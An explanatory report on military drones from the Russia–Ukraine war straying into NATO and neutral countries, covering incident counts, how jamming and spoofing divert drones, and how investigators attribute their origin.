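# Attribution and escalation when stray military drones cross into third countries

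## What is a stray military drone, and how often do they cross borders?

Early on 27 November 2026, a drone briefly entered Latvian airspace across the country's eastern border. NATO fighter jets took off in response, and Latvia, a NATO member, launched an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site. Latvia's military did not identify the stray drone's origin, though Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, noted that the governor of Russia's Leningrad region had reported a Ukrainian drone attack there.

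A stray drone is a military drone that enters a country other than the one its operators sent it to attack or observe, whatever the cause. The term covers drones that lost their way and drones whose crews routed them over a neighbouring state as a short cut. A third country is any state that is not fighting in the war, whether it is a NATO member, neutral or neither. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, military drones from the war have flown over or come down in at least eleven third countries. The small drones reported over airports and bases in Denmark, Belgium and Germany since September 2025 are a different problem, because those places seem to have been their destination.

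### The drones

Most stray drones are one of three kinds. A one-way attack drone carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. A decoy drone is a cheap aircraft used mainly to draw radar tracking and interceptor missiles away from attack drones. A reconnaissance drone carries cameras and is meant to return. The figures below are rough public estimates for the most common Russian model of each.

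| Kind | Example | Range | Speed | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack | Geran-2, the Iranian Shahed design | 1,000–2,000 km | about 180 km/h | warhead of 50–90 kg |
| Decoy | Gerbera | up to about 600 km | about 160 km/h | nothing, or a few kg of explosive |
| Reconnaissance | Orlan-10 | about 600 km in all, far less with a live video link | 90–150 km/h | cameras, about 5 kg |

Ukraine's AN-196 Liutyi is a one-way attack drone in broadly the same class as the Geran-2. Ukraine also flies a decoy, the Maya. Russia has added jet-powered Gerans that fly at least twice as fast as the propeller version, which leaves a third country less time to react.

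These categories overlap, because decoy models can also carry explosives or cameras. A Gerbera that flew over Vilnius in July 2025 and crashed on a Lithuanian training ground carried two kilograms of explosives, and in September 2026 Moldova found one fitted with a camera. A government that identifies a crashed drone as a decoy therefore hasn't established that it was harmless or that its only purpose was to distract.

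### Two flows

Strays come mainly from two campaigns, one Russian and one Ukrainian, and geography explains much of where they end up.

Russia attacks western Ukraine and Ukraine's ports on the Danube, and some of its drones cross into Poland, Romania and Moldova. The ports of Izmail and Reni are on the north bank of the Danube, opposite Romania, so a Geran-2 drone that flies half a minute past its target there enters a NATO country. Moldova lies on the direct route from the Black Sea to much of western Ukraine. On 13 September 2026, a Russian drone hit a train two kilometres from the Polish border, according to *Russia Escalates Border Strikes as More Drones Enter NATO Airspace*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. A Geran-2 covers two kilometres in about 40 seconds.

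The drones that stray into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland come from Ukraine's campaign against north-west Russia. The campaign's main targets there are Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two large oil-exporting ports on the Gulf of Finland. A drone must fly hundreds of kilometres north through Russian airspace to reach them, with Belarus, Latvia and Estonia to its left for much of the way and Finland ahead. Russia defends the area partly by jamming, which drowns out satellite navigation signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones.

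Ukraine stepped up these attacks in spring 2026, and they soon affected its neighbours. Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026) describes what followed. On 25 March one Ukrainian drone hit a chimney at Estonia's Auvere power station and another crashed in Latvia. Within days Finland identified an AN-196 on its territory. On 7 May a drone exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, Latvia, damaging four empty tanks. The defence minister resigned over slow deployment of anti-drone systems, his party left the coalition, and by 14 May the government had fallen. On 15 May Finnish authorities told 1.8 million people in and around Helsinki to stay indoors because of suspected drone activity.

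Ukrainian and Russian attacks can both send drones across borders on the same day. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes this happening on 1 September 2026. About a dozen drones appeared near the Estonian border at around 2 a.m., during a Ukrainian attack on the Leningrad region. One headed for the border city of Narva and then turned back into Russia. Half an hour later, another entered south-eastern Estonia. Hours after that, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a resident of eastern Romania found a damaged drone near the village of Viișoara.

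The pattern gives a good first guess about whose drone has arrived, but the guess can be wrong. The drone that an Italian fighter shot down over central Lithuania on 15 September 2026 was a Russian Gerbera that had come through Belarus. The drone that exploded beside a gas pipeline on the Bulgarian–Romanian border in August 2026 was probably a Ukrainian Maya, although strays in that part of Europe are usually Russian.

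### How many

The early cases were isolated. In March 2022 a Tupolev Tu-141, a large Soviet-era reconnaissance drone, flew across Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb. Both Russia and Ukraine denied that it was theirs. Three days later an Orlan-10 drone came down in northern Romania. Drones began crossing the Romanian border regularly in September 2023, when Russia was attacking the Danube ports and searchers found drone fragments near the village of Plauru. A drone crashed in Latvia in September 2024. The problem spread in 2025. Gerbera drones reached Lithuania in July, a Ukrainian drone exploded in an Estonian field in August, and about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night in September. Crossings have been far more frequent since then.

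Moldova publishes the fullest series of incident counts. Its defence ministry recorded 4 incidents in 2022, 6 in 2023, 10 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 44 in 2026 by 24 September (Cauliuc, *În 2026, cazurile de încălcare a spațiului aerian al R. Moldova*, 2026). The 2026 total was 69 in early November (Moldpres, *Republica Moldova a înregistrat 69 de încălcări ale spațiului aerian*, 2026) and 87 by the end of that month, which brought the count since 2022 to 124 (Pirv, *Republica Moldova a înregistrat în noiembrie cele mai multe incidente cu drone*, 2026). Nearly half of those 87 incidents came after 24 September. November had 20, the most of any month in 2026: 12 overflights, 4 overflights that ended in an explosion on the ground, and 4 discoveries of wreckage. Eight of the 20 came on 17 November.

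Romania's defence ministry, known as MApN, counts more narrowly. Its tally of 26 July 2026 lists 100 Russian attacks close to the Romanian border since the war began and 33 cases of drones entering Romanian airspace, according to Europa FM's *Bilanț MApN* (2026). Agerpres, the state news agency, reported the same total of 33 in *MApN* (2026). Of those cases, 15 occurred in the almost four years of war before 2026 and 18 in under seven months of 2026. Romanian pilots shot down such drones for the first time in the week of the tally, starting with one that an F-16 hit near Padina on 24 July, according to MApN's *Drona doborata de un pilot roman in spatiul aerian national*. More than a dozen further Russian drones entered Romania between August and the end of October.

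The news outlet Novaya Gazeta Europe counted 12 drone incidents in Latvia, 7 in Lithuania and 5 in Estonia between the start of 2025 and 21 May 2026 (*At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states*, 2026). Drones continued to cross into the Baltic states through the summer and autumn.

| Where | Before 2026 | 2026 | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | 37 since 2022 | 87 by 30 November | drones, decoys, missiles and wreckage | Cauliuc; Pirv |
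| Romania | 15 since the war began | 18 by 26 July | Russian drones entering airspace | Europa FM |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 9 in 2025 | at least 15 by 21 May | drones in the air or on the ground | Novaya Gazeta Europe |

Poland and Finland fit such a table badly. Most of the drones in Poland's record crossed on one night in September 2025, and the others came singly before and after it. The latest was a jet-powered Geran-5 that spent at least ten minutes over eastern Poland on 23 November 2026. Finland's cases begin in March 2026 and cluster in that spring.

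The rows are only roughly comparable because they count different things. Of the 81 Moldovan incidents up to 24 September, 45 involved drones, 12 decoys and 6 missiles; 17 were finds of fragments, and one involved a balloon-like object. Romania's 33 covers entries into airspace, while broader public tallies that add wreckage and Ukrainian equipment reach at least 70. Europa FM noted that the ministry's summary did not mention the drone that hit an apartment block in Galați in May. Official figures also change. In late July the Moldovan ministry counted 60 incidents since 2022, the total given in BlackSeaNews' *У Молдові підрахували, скільки ракет і дронів порушували її повітряний простір*, including 21 in 2025. By September its figure for 2025 was 17.

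Some crossings are counted late or never. Moldova's ministry acknowledged that the army's surveillance systems had missed some of the aircraft, and Lithuanian officials said their systems had missed the drone carrying explosives that crashed there in May 2026. These drones are small and often fly low, so people on the ground are frequently the first to detect them. In June 2026, villagers at Rachelu, a few kilometres from the Danube, found a crashed drone with an explosive charge (Cozmei, 2026, *O dronă cu încărcătură explozivă, găsită prăbușită într-o localitate de lângă Dunăre*). In September, the Romanian authorities were collecting fragments, some with explosives, from a beach and from the sea (Marin, 2026, *Zi plină cu intervenții pe litoral și la granița cu Ucraina*). Wreckage in the water gives little idea of when the drone fell or whether it flew over Romania.

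Counts also depend on whether they measure incidents or drones. The incursion into Poland one night in September 2025 was one incident but involved about 20 drones. Novaya Gazeta Europe considered its own total probably an undercount because authorities often did not specify how many aircraft had crossed. A drone can also be counted more than once. On the night of 10 November 2026, a single drone passed through Polish, Lithuanian, Latvian and Estonian airspace before returning to Russia, and it could appear in four national totals. False alarms make counting harder too. On 19 May 2026, a Latvian alert stopped trains and interrupted school exams, but the authorities later found no evidence that any drone had entered. The Romanian defence ministry's *Informatie de presa* of 6 December 2026 refers only to a "possible" aerial target about 30 kilometres from Sulina, on the Black Sea coast.

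The upward trend holds despite all of this, since Moldova's count rose fivefold in a year with the same ministry counting. But the counts don't show what share of drones go astray. Both sides now launch far more long-range drones than they did in 2022, so strays would have multiplied even if each drone were no more likely to stray. More searching and a greater willingness to report probably also raise the counts.

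### Origin, cause, intent and responsibility

Public debate about a stray drone tends to conflate four questions. Origin is which state built and launched the drone. Cause is what brought it across the border: an order, a fault, jamming, spoofing or a software error. Intent is whether someone meant it to enter the third country. Responsibility is who has to answer for the crossing, politically or legally.

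A hypothetical case shows why origin, cause, intent and responsibility are separate questions. A drone crashes in a field in a neutral country. Its parts and radar track show that the attacker in a nearby war built it and launched it at the defender's fuel depot, which settles origin. Its memory chip shows that its computed position jumped by 80 kilometres as it passed one of the defender's transmitters, so the cause was spoofing. The transmitter's crew may have wanted the drone to land in the neutral country, or may only have wanted it away from the depot, and the false signal could look the same either way. If a captured log proves that the crew was thinking only of the depot, that settles intent. Responsibility is still open, because the attacker chose a route close to a neutral border and past a transmitter it knew about, and the defender broadcast false positions beside that border.

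Officials often answer one of these questions while seeming to answer another. After a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026, Ukraine apologised and said that Russia had redirected it by electronic warfare. Ukraine thus conceded that the drone was its own, but asserted a cause that shifted responsibility to Russia. NATO ambassadors met on 12 August after violations of Polish and Romanian airspace and repeated that Russia "bears full responsibility", as quoted in *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (Dumitrescu, 2026). One can hold Russia responsible because it started the war and chooses to attack targets next to the border, without believing that anyone in Moscow meant a particular drone to cross.

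For NATO members, the answers bear on two articles of the alliance's founding treaty. Article 4 requires members only to consult together whenever any of them believes that a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. Poland invoked it after the September 2025 incursion. Article 5 requires members to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then assist the victim with whatever action it considers necessary, which may include armed force. Moldova, which has the highest official count in the table, is not a NATO member and can invoke neither article.

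## How do jamming and spoofing send a drone into the wrong country?

A drone bound for Ust-Luga or Primorsk flies for several hours, and its crew may have no radio contact with it for much of that time. The crew therefore loads the route into the autopilot before launch, as a list of waypoints with latitudes and longitudes. Many times a second during the flight, the autopilot estimates the drone's position, compares the estimate with the line to the next waypoint, and moves the control surfaces to close the gap. Any error in the estimate therefore becomes an error in the drone's real path.

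A drone estimates its position mainly from satellite signals. GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou) transmit precise time signals from about 20,000 km up. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and converts the delay into a distance. It needs four distances to compute its position and correct its clock. The position is usually accurate to within a few metres, according to Traficom's *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024), a regularly updated account by the Finnish communications regulator.

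Between satellite fixes, the drone relies on inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure changes in its speed and gyroscopes measure its rotation, and from these the autopilot works out how far it has moved and in what direction. Nobody can jam this process because it uses no outside signal, but small measurement errors add up, so the position estimate drifts until the next satellite fix corrects it. Many drones also carry a compass and an airspeed sensor, which help with heading and speed but can't detect the wind. A 20 km/h crosswind moves a drone 10 km sideways in half an hour.

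### What jamming does

Satellite signals are so faint near the ground that a modest transmitter on the same frequencies can drown them out. The navigation system then switches to another mode, such as inertial navigation (*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, 2025). The drone keeps flying, but its estimate of its position begins to drift.

If a drone's heading is wrong by a constant 5 degrees, it will be about 8.7 km off course after flying 100 km (100 × sin 5°). At 180 km/h, it covers those 100 km in 33 minutes.

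If an accelerometer has a constant bias *a* of one thousandth of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, or about 0.0098 m/s², the uncorrected position error after a time *t* is ½*at*². After ten minutes the error is ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 km, and after twenty minutes it is about 7 km. Even a perfect accelerometer produces the same effect if the gyroscopes put the horizontal wrong by only 0.06 degrees, because a little of gravity's pull then registers as sideways acceleration.

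The simple formula overstates the error on long flights. It gives 64 km after an hour, whereas a well-built inertial system with the same bias would be off by about 8 km. As the position error grows, the computed direction of "down" tilts with the curve of the Earth, and part of gravity then offsets the bias. This makes the error oscillate with a period of about 84 minutes instead of growing forever. With cheap gyroscopes, the error still grows because their own drift keeps adding to it, so the real figure for a mass-produced drone depends heavily on the quality of its gyroscopes.

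A single small jammer pushes a drone only a limited distance off course. In a May 2026 interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, relayed by ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*, Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology described a network of many small jammers protecting Russian strategic sites, each covering a radius of about 25 km and reportedly mounted in places such as mobile phone towers. A drone flying at 180 km/h would cross one such circle in at most 17 minutes. By the formula above, it would come out about 5 km off course, then steer back to its route once its receiver regained the satellites. But if the circles overlap, the drone has no gap in which to recover.

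A drone's height also affects how much jamming reaches it. Traficom explains that jamming meant to protect a site can disturb aircraft several hundred kilometres away, but receivers on the ground only up to dozens of kilometres away. The signals travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and the curve of the Earth shield a low receiver. Estonian firefighters had this problem when flying drones over wildfires a little over 30 km from Russia. Some crews could control their drones only up to about 35 metres, according to ERR News' *GPS jamming in Ida-Viru County hampering firefighting work*. An attack drone that flies low to avoid radar is therefore also shielded from distant jammers, and more of them can reach it whenever it climbs.

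### What spoofing does

A spoofed receiver still produces a fix, but the fix is wrong. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) explains that jamming makes the blue dot on a phone's map turn grey and disappear, while spoofing leaves it on the map in the wrong place. Spoofing therefore may not trigger a drone's switch to inertial navigation.

Suppose a drone is flying due north, exactly on its route, when false signals make its receiver compute a position 20 km west of the true one. The autopilot steers east until the computed position is back on the route, which puts the drone 20 km east of it. The drone then continues north, parallel to its route, with no sign on board that anything is wrong. Because spoofing shifts the drone in the direction opposite to the false position, a spoofer would have to give a northbound drone a false position to the east to push it west into Latvia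 or Estonia.

The spoofing researchers have observed in the Baltic is often cruder than a steady offset. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) looked for it in the positions ships broadcast by radio from mid-December 2025 to early February 2026. Possible spoofing events clustered around Kaliningrad (the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania) and St Petersburg. Ships entering and leaving Gdańsk appeared to jump to a few fixed false locations, and ships as far away as Bornholm and the waters north-east of Estonia appeared to jump to the same ones.

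If a spoofer fed a drone a fixed false position, rather than shifting its true position by an offset, the autopilot would keep computing the same bearing to the next waypoint and register no progress. The drone would fly straight until it left the transmitter's range or ran out of fuel, and could end up hundreds of kilometres from its route.

Good navigation software guards against this by comparing the satellite fix with the inertial estimate. If the fix jumps 50 km, the software can reject it, which leaves the drone no worse off than under jamming. Slow changes are harder to catch. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that a spoofer can imitate natural drift to stay below the alarm threshold.

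### Can a spoofer choose where the drone goes?

Spoofing can, in principle, send a drone into the wrong country. The same survey says that an attacker can steer an aircraft off its route into restricted airspace or hostile territory. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* gives Iran's capture of an American drone in 2011 as an example, although the evidence that Iran used spoofing is largely its own account. In September 2026, testers at Jammertest, a yearly exercise in Norway, fed a helicopter's GPS a false track for 40 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS* (2026). The test shows that a spoofer can keep a receiver on a false track for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about an uncooperative drone because it was a planned trial.

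Steering a drone precisely by spoofing is difficult. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) assumes, for an attack that the drone doesn't detect, that the attacker can observe the drone's true position from outside and keeps adjusting the false signal to match. Against a one-way attack drone, the defender would also have to guess the next waypoint, because the autopilot's response depends on it. The drones also come in large groups. Russia said it shot down more than 60 in one attack on Primorsk in May 2026, according to 560 The Answer's *Europe faces a Ukrainian drone problem as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). A false signal broadcast over a wide area reaches all of them at once, along with every ship and airliner in range.

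Marek Kohv reaches a similar view in *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, written for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Claims that Russia systematically "takes over" Ukrainian drones and redirects them into NATO territory are likely exaggerated, Kohv writes, and navigation errors caused by disruption are more plausible in most cases.

This argument doesn't exclude a middle possibility. A spoofer that broadcast a steady offset to the east would push every northbound drone that accepted it westwards, without anyone tracking a particular drone or choosing a crash site. That would take much less skill than guiding a drone to a chosen power station. The technical literature can't settle whether Russia has done this on purpose.

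### Why protection helps only partly

The main hardware defence is a controlled reception pattern antenna, which has several elements. An ordinary antenna picks up signals from the whole sky. With several elements, the receiver can combine their outputs so that signals from a jammer's direction largely cancel out, while it still receives most satellites. The method also helps against spoofing, because genuine signals arrive from all over the sky while a single spoofer's arrive from one place. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) is part of a line of research that uses the method against both jamming and spoofing.

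But an antenna with *n* elements can cancel signals from at most *n* − 1 directions. A four-element antenna can therefore handle three jammers, and a dense network of the kind Müürsepp described could expose it to more. Cancelling a jammer also blocks any satellite signal from the same direction, and a strong enough jammer still gets through.

Traficom recommends receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies, so that if one suffers interference, the others still work. This works well against a cheap jammer in a passing car but less well near Kaliningrad, where a ship in 2025 recorded forged GPS signals together with jamming of Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. That combination leaves the receiver with the forged signals and little to check them against.

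Galileo also offers authentication, a cryptographic check that lets a receiver confirm that a navigation message is genuine. Saiful Islam and colleagues at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute tested it under real jamming, using a stationary receiver in eastern Estonia. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports that the receiver never lost the satellites completely, but its signals degraded on all three frequency bands and its position became less accurate. Authentication failed at times even though nobody was spoofing. A drone that trusted only authenticated messages would have discarded genuine signals at those moments, while a less strict setting would have left it open to forged ones.

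### Interference around Kaliningrad and the Gulf of Finland

The longest series of measurements near Kaliningrad comes from Gdynia Maritime University and GPSPATRON, a company that makes interference detectors. In 2024 they ran a sensor on land in Gdynia for six months and recorded 84 hours of interference, most of it jamming, according to RNTF's *GNSS Disruption at Sea Level* (2025). In 2025 they took offshore measurements from a research vessel 55–60 km from the Kaliningrad coast.

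GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University's *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025) reports 101 hours of spoofing and another 33 hours of jamming alone between 23 June and the end of July. Over one 48-hour period at the start of July, spoofing lasted nearly 30 hours. The signals came from four transmitters, one forging GPS and three jamming, which switched on and off together. The researchers concluded that someone was coordinating them centrally.

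The reported shift from simple jamming in 2024 to combined jamming and spoofing in 2025 may be partly due to moving the sensor from land to a ship. The same signal was up to 15 decibels stronger at sea than in port, about 30 times the power. In the first half of October 2025, when the ship stayed in port, the detector logged more than nine hours of jamming and less than two minutes of spoofing. The land sensor used in 2024 could therefore have missed spoofing that a ship would have picked up.

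Satellite navigation interference near the Polish coast remained heavy in 2026. Two monitoring stations detected it during 11.39 per cent of June, an average of more than two and a half hours a day (Kusier, 2026, *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet*). Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications, which has a station in Gdańsk, found significant disruption on 63 per cent of days in the first half of August (Parsonson, 2026, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast*). The institute attributes the disruption to electronic warfare systems in the Baltic region (Galka Reczko, 2026, *Phones drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland*).

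| Place and period | Sensor | Interference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdynia, six months of 2024 | one, on land | 84 hours, about 2% of the time | RNTF |
| Gulf of Gdańsk, 23 June–31 July 2025 | one, on a ship | about 17% of the time | GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University |
| Polish coast, June 2026 | two stations | 11.39% of the time | Kusier |
| Gdańsk, first half of August 2026 | one station | significant on 63% of days | Parsonson |

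The longest record of GPS interference around the Gulf of Finland comes from reports by airline crews and air traffic services. Traficom received 61 reports in 2022, 236 in 2023 and 2,800 in 2024, and interference has occurred daily in southern Finland since January 2024. The total fell to 1,704 in 2025, but Traficom had narrowed its reporting criteria in May 2024. In the first four months of 2026 it received 940 reports, more than half of the previous year's total. By April, aircraft over southern and central Finland were encountering interference around the clock, according to Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026). Ukraine was stepping up its attacks on the two ports in the same months, which is consistent with Russia jamming mainly to protect them.

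Researchers can locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several sensors. A difference of one microsecond means the transmitter is 300 metres closer to one sensor than to the other, and several such differences together give its position. Jarosław Cydejko of Gdynia Maritime University and his colleagues set up stations around the Gulf of Gdańsk and traced interference, to within about a kilometre, to two sites on the Kaliningrad coast, both near known Russian electronic warfare units. Station HYPO's *Russia jams GPS in the Baltic states* (2025) notes that satellite images from 2018 show a Murmansk-BN system in the area, but that system jams long-range radio communications, so its presence doesn't identify the equipment that interferes with satellite navigation. The Estonian website am.ee places another system, Tobol, at Pionersky, also on the Kaliningrad coast.

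St Petersburg is the region's other persistent hotspot, according to Indian Defense News' *Researchers home in on origins of Russia's Baltic GPS jamming* (2025). Transmitters there are harder to locate because at least one moved around the outskirts of the city. ERR News' *Russia's new jammer increases GPS interference on Estonia's eastern border* reports that Estonia's interior minister confirmed Russia had brought extra jamming equipment to the Kingisepp area, about 20 km from the Estonian border. Kingisepp is about 35 km south of Ust-Luga.

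*Chasing Lightning* (2026) traces powerful bursts of interference on 75 days to a source in space. Receivers around the Baltic were consistently the most affected. In the worst case, at a Polish station in 2025, signal quality fell by 10 decibels, a factor of ten. A degraded signal in the region therefore doesn't by itself prove that a Russian ground station was transmitting nearby.

Governments are sometimes cautious about blaming another state for interference. On 21–23 November 2026, aircraft crews reported strong GPS interference around Stockholm, and monitoring services showed disruption near Helsinki and Tallinn. The interference coincided with a drone attack on the Russian cargo ship Sparta II in the Gulf of Finland. Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm, but declined to blame a foreign state without specific evidence, according to InternetUA's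 *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026).

### The crossings of March 2026

In late March 2026, Ukraine's attacks on ports on the Gulf of Finland sent stray drones into four countries within ten days. On 23 March, a Ukrainian drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania, about 30 km from Belarus. Lithuanian radars had not detected it. According to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by the Polish state research centre OSW, Russian electronic warfare had probably sent the drone off course during an attack on Primorsk.

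On 25 March another drone crashed in Latvia's Krāslava district, the same morning that one struck the Auvere power station in Estonia. Latvian and Estonian radars did detect these drones, which may have been aimed at Ust-Luga. On 29 March two more came down in south-eastern Finland, and on 1 April border guards found a drone on the ice of Lake Pyhäjärvi, near the Russian border, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Ukraine apologised to Finland and said Russian electronic warfare had thrown its drones off course.

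That explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is circumstantial. In *Work at the site of the crashed drone in Latvia* (2026), the Latvian National Armed Forces identified the Krāslava drone as Ukrainian from its wreckage and said it flew in from Russia. On the cause, they said only that Russia uses electronic warfare, which can change the flight paths of Ukrainian drones, and gave no data on what happened to this one.

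The Auvere plant is about 45 km from Ust-Luga, and the Finnish border is about 50 km from Primorsk, so a position error of a few tens of kilometres could account for crossings there. A drone could also have crossed by missing its port and flying on for a quarter of an hour.

The Lithuanian case is harder to explain. The crash site, Lake Lavysas, is about 700 km from Primorsk. A straight line to Primorsk from north-eastern Ukraine passes some 400 km east of the lake, and even a line from Lutsk, in the north-west, passes about 100 km east. With a heading error of 5 degrees, a drone must fly more than 1,100 km to end up 100 km off its line, so ordinary drift after a spell of jamming is unlikely to have taken it there. A large false position, a badly wrong heading or a technical fault would fit better, but public evidence does not show which occurred.

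Kohv points out that Ukraine has launched hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia, and relatively few have strayed into the Baltic states or Finland. Interference can therefore explain the strays even if it only occasionally sends a drone over a border.

### Other causes of the same track

A drone with a technical fault can look exactly like a jammed drone on radar. A badly calibrated compass produces the constant heading error of the first example, and a failed receiver leaves the drone with only inertial navigation, just as jamming does. A crew can also enter a waypoint wrongly, and the drone then flies accurately to the wrong place.

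Air defence can send a drone off course without bringing it down. Shrapnel that bends a control surface may leave the autopilot unable to hold its course, and shrapnel that cuts an antenna cable stops the drone from getting its position from satellites. The drone may then fly a long way and cross a nearby border. When Russia shoots down dozens of drones in a night, it probably damages others that keep flying.

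The risk also depends on how close the drone's route runs to the border. During the Ukrainian attack of 1 September 2026, Estonian forces watched drones fly parallel to the Estonian and Latvian borders. An error of 8.7 km puts a drone in another country if its route is 5 km from the border, but not if it is 50 km away. Moving the route east can lengthen the flight and take the drone past more Russian air defences. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, still asked Ukraine in May 2026 to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible".

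## How do investigators establish whose drone it was?

Investigators first have to establish that there was a drone. In March 2025, detectors at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, northern Italy, recorded radio frequencies linked to a Russian-made drone. Decode39's *Hybrid warfare alert in Italy* reports that investigators' sources described five overflights in five or six days, although nobody had seen the aircraft. Milan prosecutors opened an espionage investigation. On 31 March, the Commission said it had detected no suspected Russian drone threat to the site (ANSA, *EC says found no zone threat to Ispra centre security*, 2025).

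By May the centre's security system had recorded 21 drone overflights, but the prosecutors concluded that none had happened. According to the news site ThePrint, a phone signal booster in a nearby home had been interfering with the system. Detectors of this kind look for the radio link between a small drone and its operator, and signals from other transmitters can look similar. Because all 21 alarms had the same cause, the later ones provided almost no further evidence of a drone. These detectors also miss any drone that transmits nothing, such as an attack drone following a pre-loaded route.

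Danish police spent nine months investigating the objects that shut Copenhagen Airport on 22 September 2025, then closed the case without suspects. They said they could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity, Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) reported in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*. The lack of proof at the airport doesn't show that every Danish sighting was false, because the Danish armed forces concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had flown over military sites several times that month.

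Radar also produces false alarms. On 13 June 2026 the Lithuanian military issued an air-raid warning for Vilnius County after detecting a trace typical of an unmanned aircraft, but the object turned out to be a weather balloon. Daily Baltic's *NKVC says Varėna object likely was not Ukrainian drone* (2026) reports that an object near Vilnius on 13 September was a flock of birds.

The opposite error, missing a real drone, is more dangerous. After air-raid alerts on 3 June 2026, the Estonian military said that no drones had reached the country, although several people in Võru had heard a noise that could have been one (Estonia News' *Air threat alert*). A week later, an attack drone carrying five kilograms of explosives was found in Rõuge municipality, in the same county. Estonia News' *Attack drone carrying 5 kilograms of explosives found in south Estonia* links it only tentatively to the 3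 June alerts, but if the link is right, the residents heard a drone that the military missed.

### Radar, sound and sightings

A radar track gives a drone's position, height, speed and heading over time. Investigators can use this data to tell a drone from a balloon, which moves with the wind, or a jet-powered Geran from a propeller-driven one. The data is much less useful for telling a Russian propeller drone from a Ukrainian one, because Russia's Geran-2 and Gerbera and Ukraine's AN-196 fly at broadly similar speeds.

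Investigators can also trace the track back towards the launch site, but the curve of the Earth limits how far. A radar can detect an aircraft out to roughly 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the aircraft in metres. With an antenna 20 metres up, the range is about 60 km for a drone flying at 100 metres and about 150 km for one at 1,000 metres. A drone that took off in Ukraine and flew north through Russia has covered most of its route before a Baltic radar on the ground can detect it. Any records of the earlier part of the track would be Russian or Belarusian.

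Sound recordings can supply some of the missing evidence. The pitch of a propeller drone depends on its engine speed and number of blades. A two-bladed propeller turning 100 times a second hums at about 200 hertz. As a drone passes overhead at 180 km/h, the Doppler effect lowers the hum from about 234 hertz to 174, and investigators can work out the speed from the ratio. Recordings from several places also show the drone's direction. If two phones are 10 km apart along the route and the second records it 200 seconds after the first, the drone was flying at 180 km/h from the first phone towards the second.

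Drones with similar engines sound alike, and wind and echoes blur recordings, so sound is better evidence of when and where a drone flew than of who launched it.

A pilot who gets close enough to see a drone can sometimes identify its type. In March 2026 Finland sent F/A-18 Hornet jets to look at objects approaching its territorial waters, and the air force identified one as a Ukrainian AN-196 before it crashed near Kouvola, according to The Star's *Finland reports territorial violation by drones, at least one from Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine builds the AN-196, so the drone's type was strong evidence of its origin. An interception doesn't always give that much certainty. After Romanian F-16s shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026, the Estonian Defence Forces called it only "likely" Ukrainian in *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026).

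### Wreckage

Wreckage usually gives the best evidence of origin. Examiners compare its wing shape, materials, engine, wiring and warhead with those of known drones. Latvia's military identified the Krāslava drone of 25 March 2026 this way in less than a day, according to the Latvian National Armed Forces' *A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified* (2026).

Serial numbers can further narrow down a drone's origin. If a drone's number falls between those of two Geran-2s that came down in Ukraine in the same month, it probably left the factory at around the same time as those two. Linking the number to a particular launch requires the records of the unit that fired the drone, which a third country can rarely get.

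Comparing a drone with known models is less reliable when several countries use the same design. Russia's Geran-2 and the American LUCAS both copy Iran's Shahed-136. The design of the Soviet-era Tu-141 that crashed in Zagreb could not show which former Soviet state had launched it. Paint and labels are weaker evidence still, because Iranian-built Shaheds carried the Russian name Geran-2 when Russia fired them at Ukraine in 2022.

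When little of the airframe survives, shared components make a drone harder to identify. Russian and Ukrainian manufacturers both use commercial microchips, small motors and satellite receivers, many of them made in China or the West, so a circuit board with a Chinese chip could come from either side's drone. A part that only one factory makes, or an unusual way of joining two common parts, is much stronger evidence.

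Even a perfect identification of the airframe shows only who built it. Armies can repair and relaunch captured drones, so the builder and the launcher may be different states.

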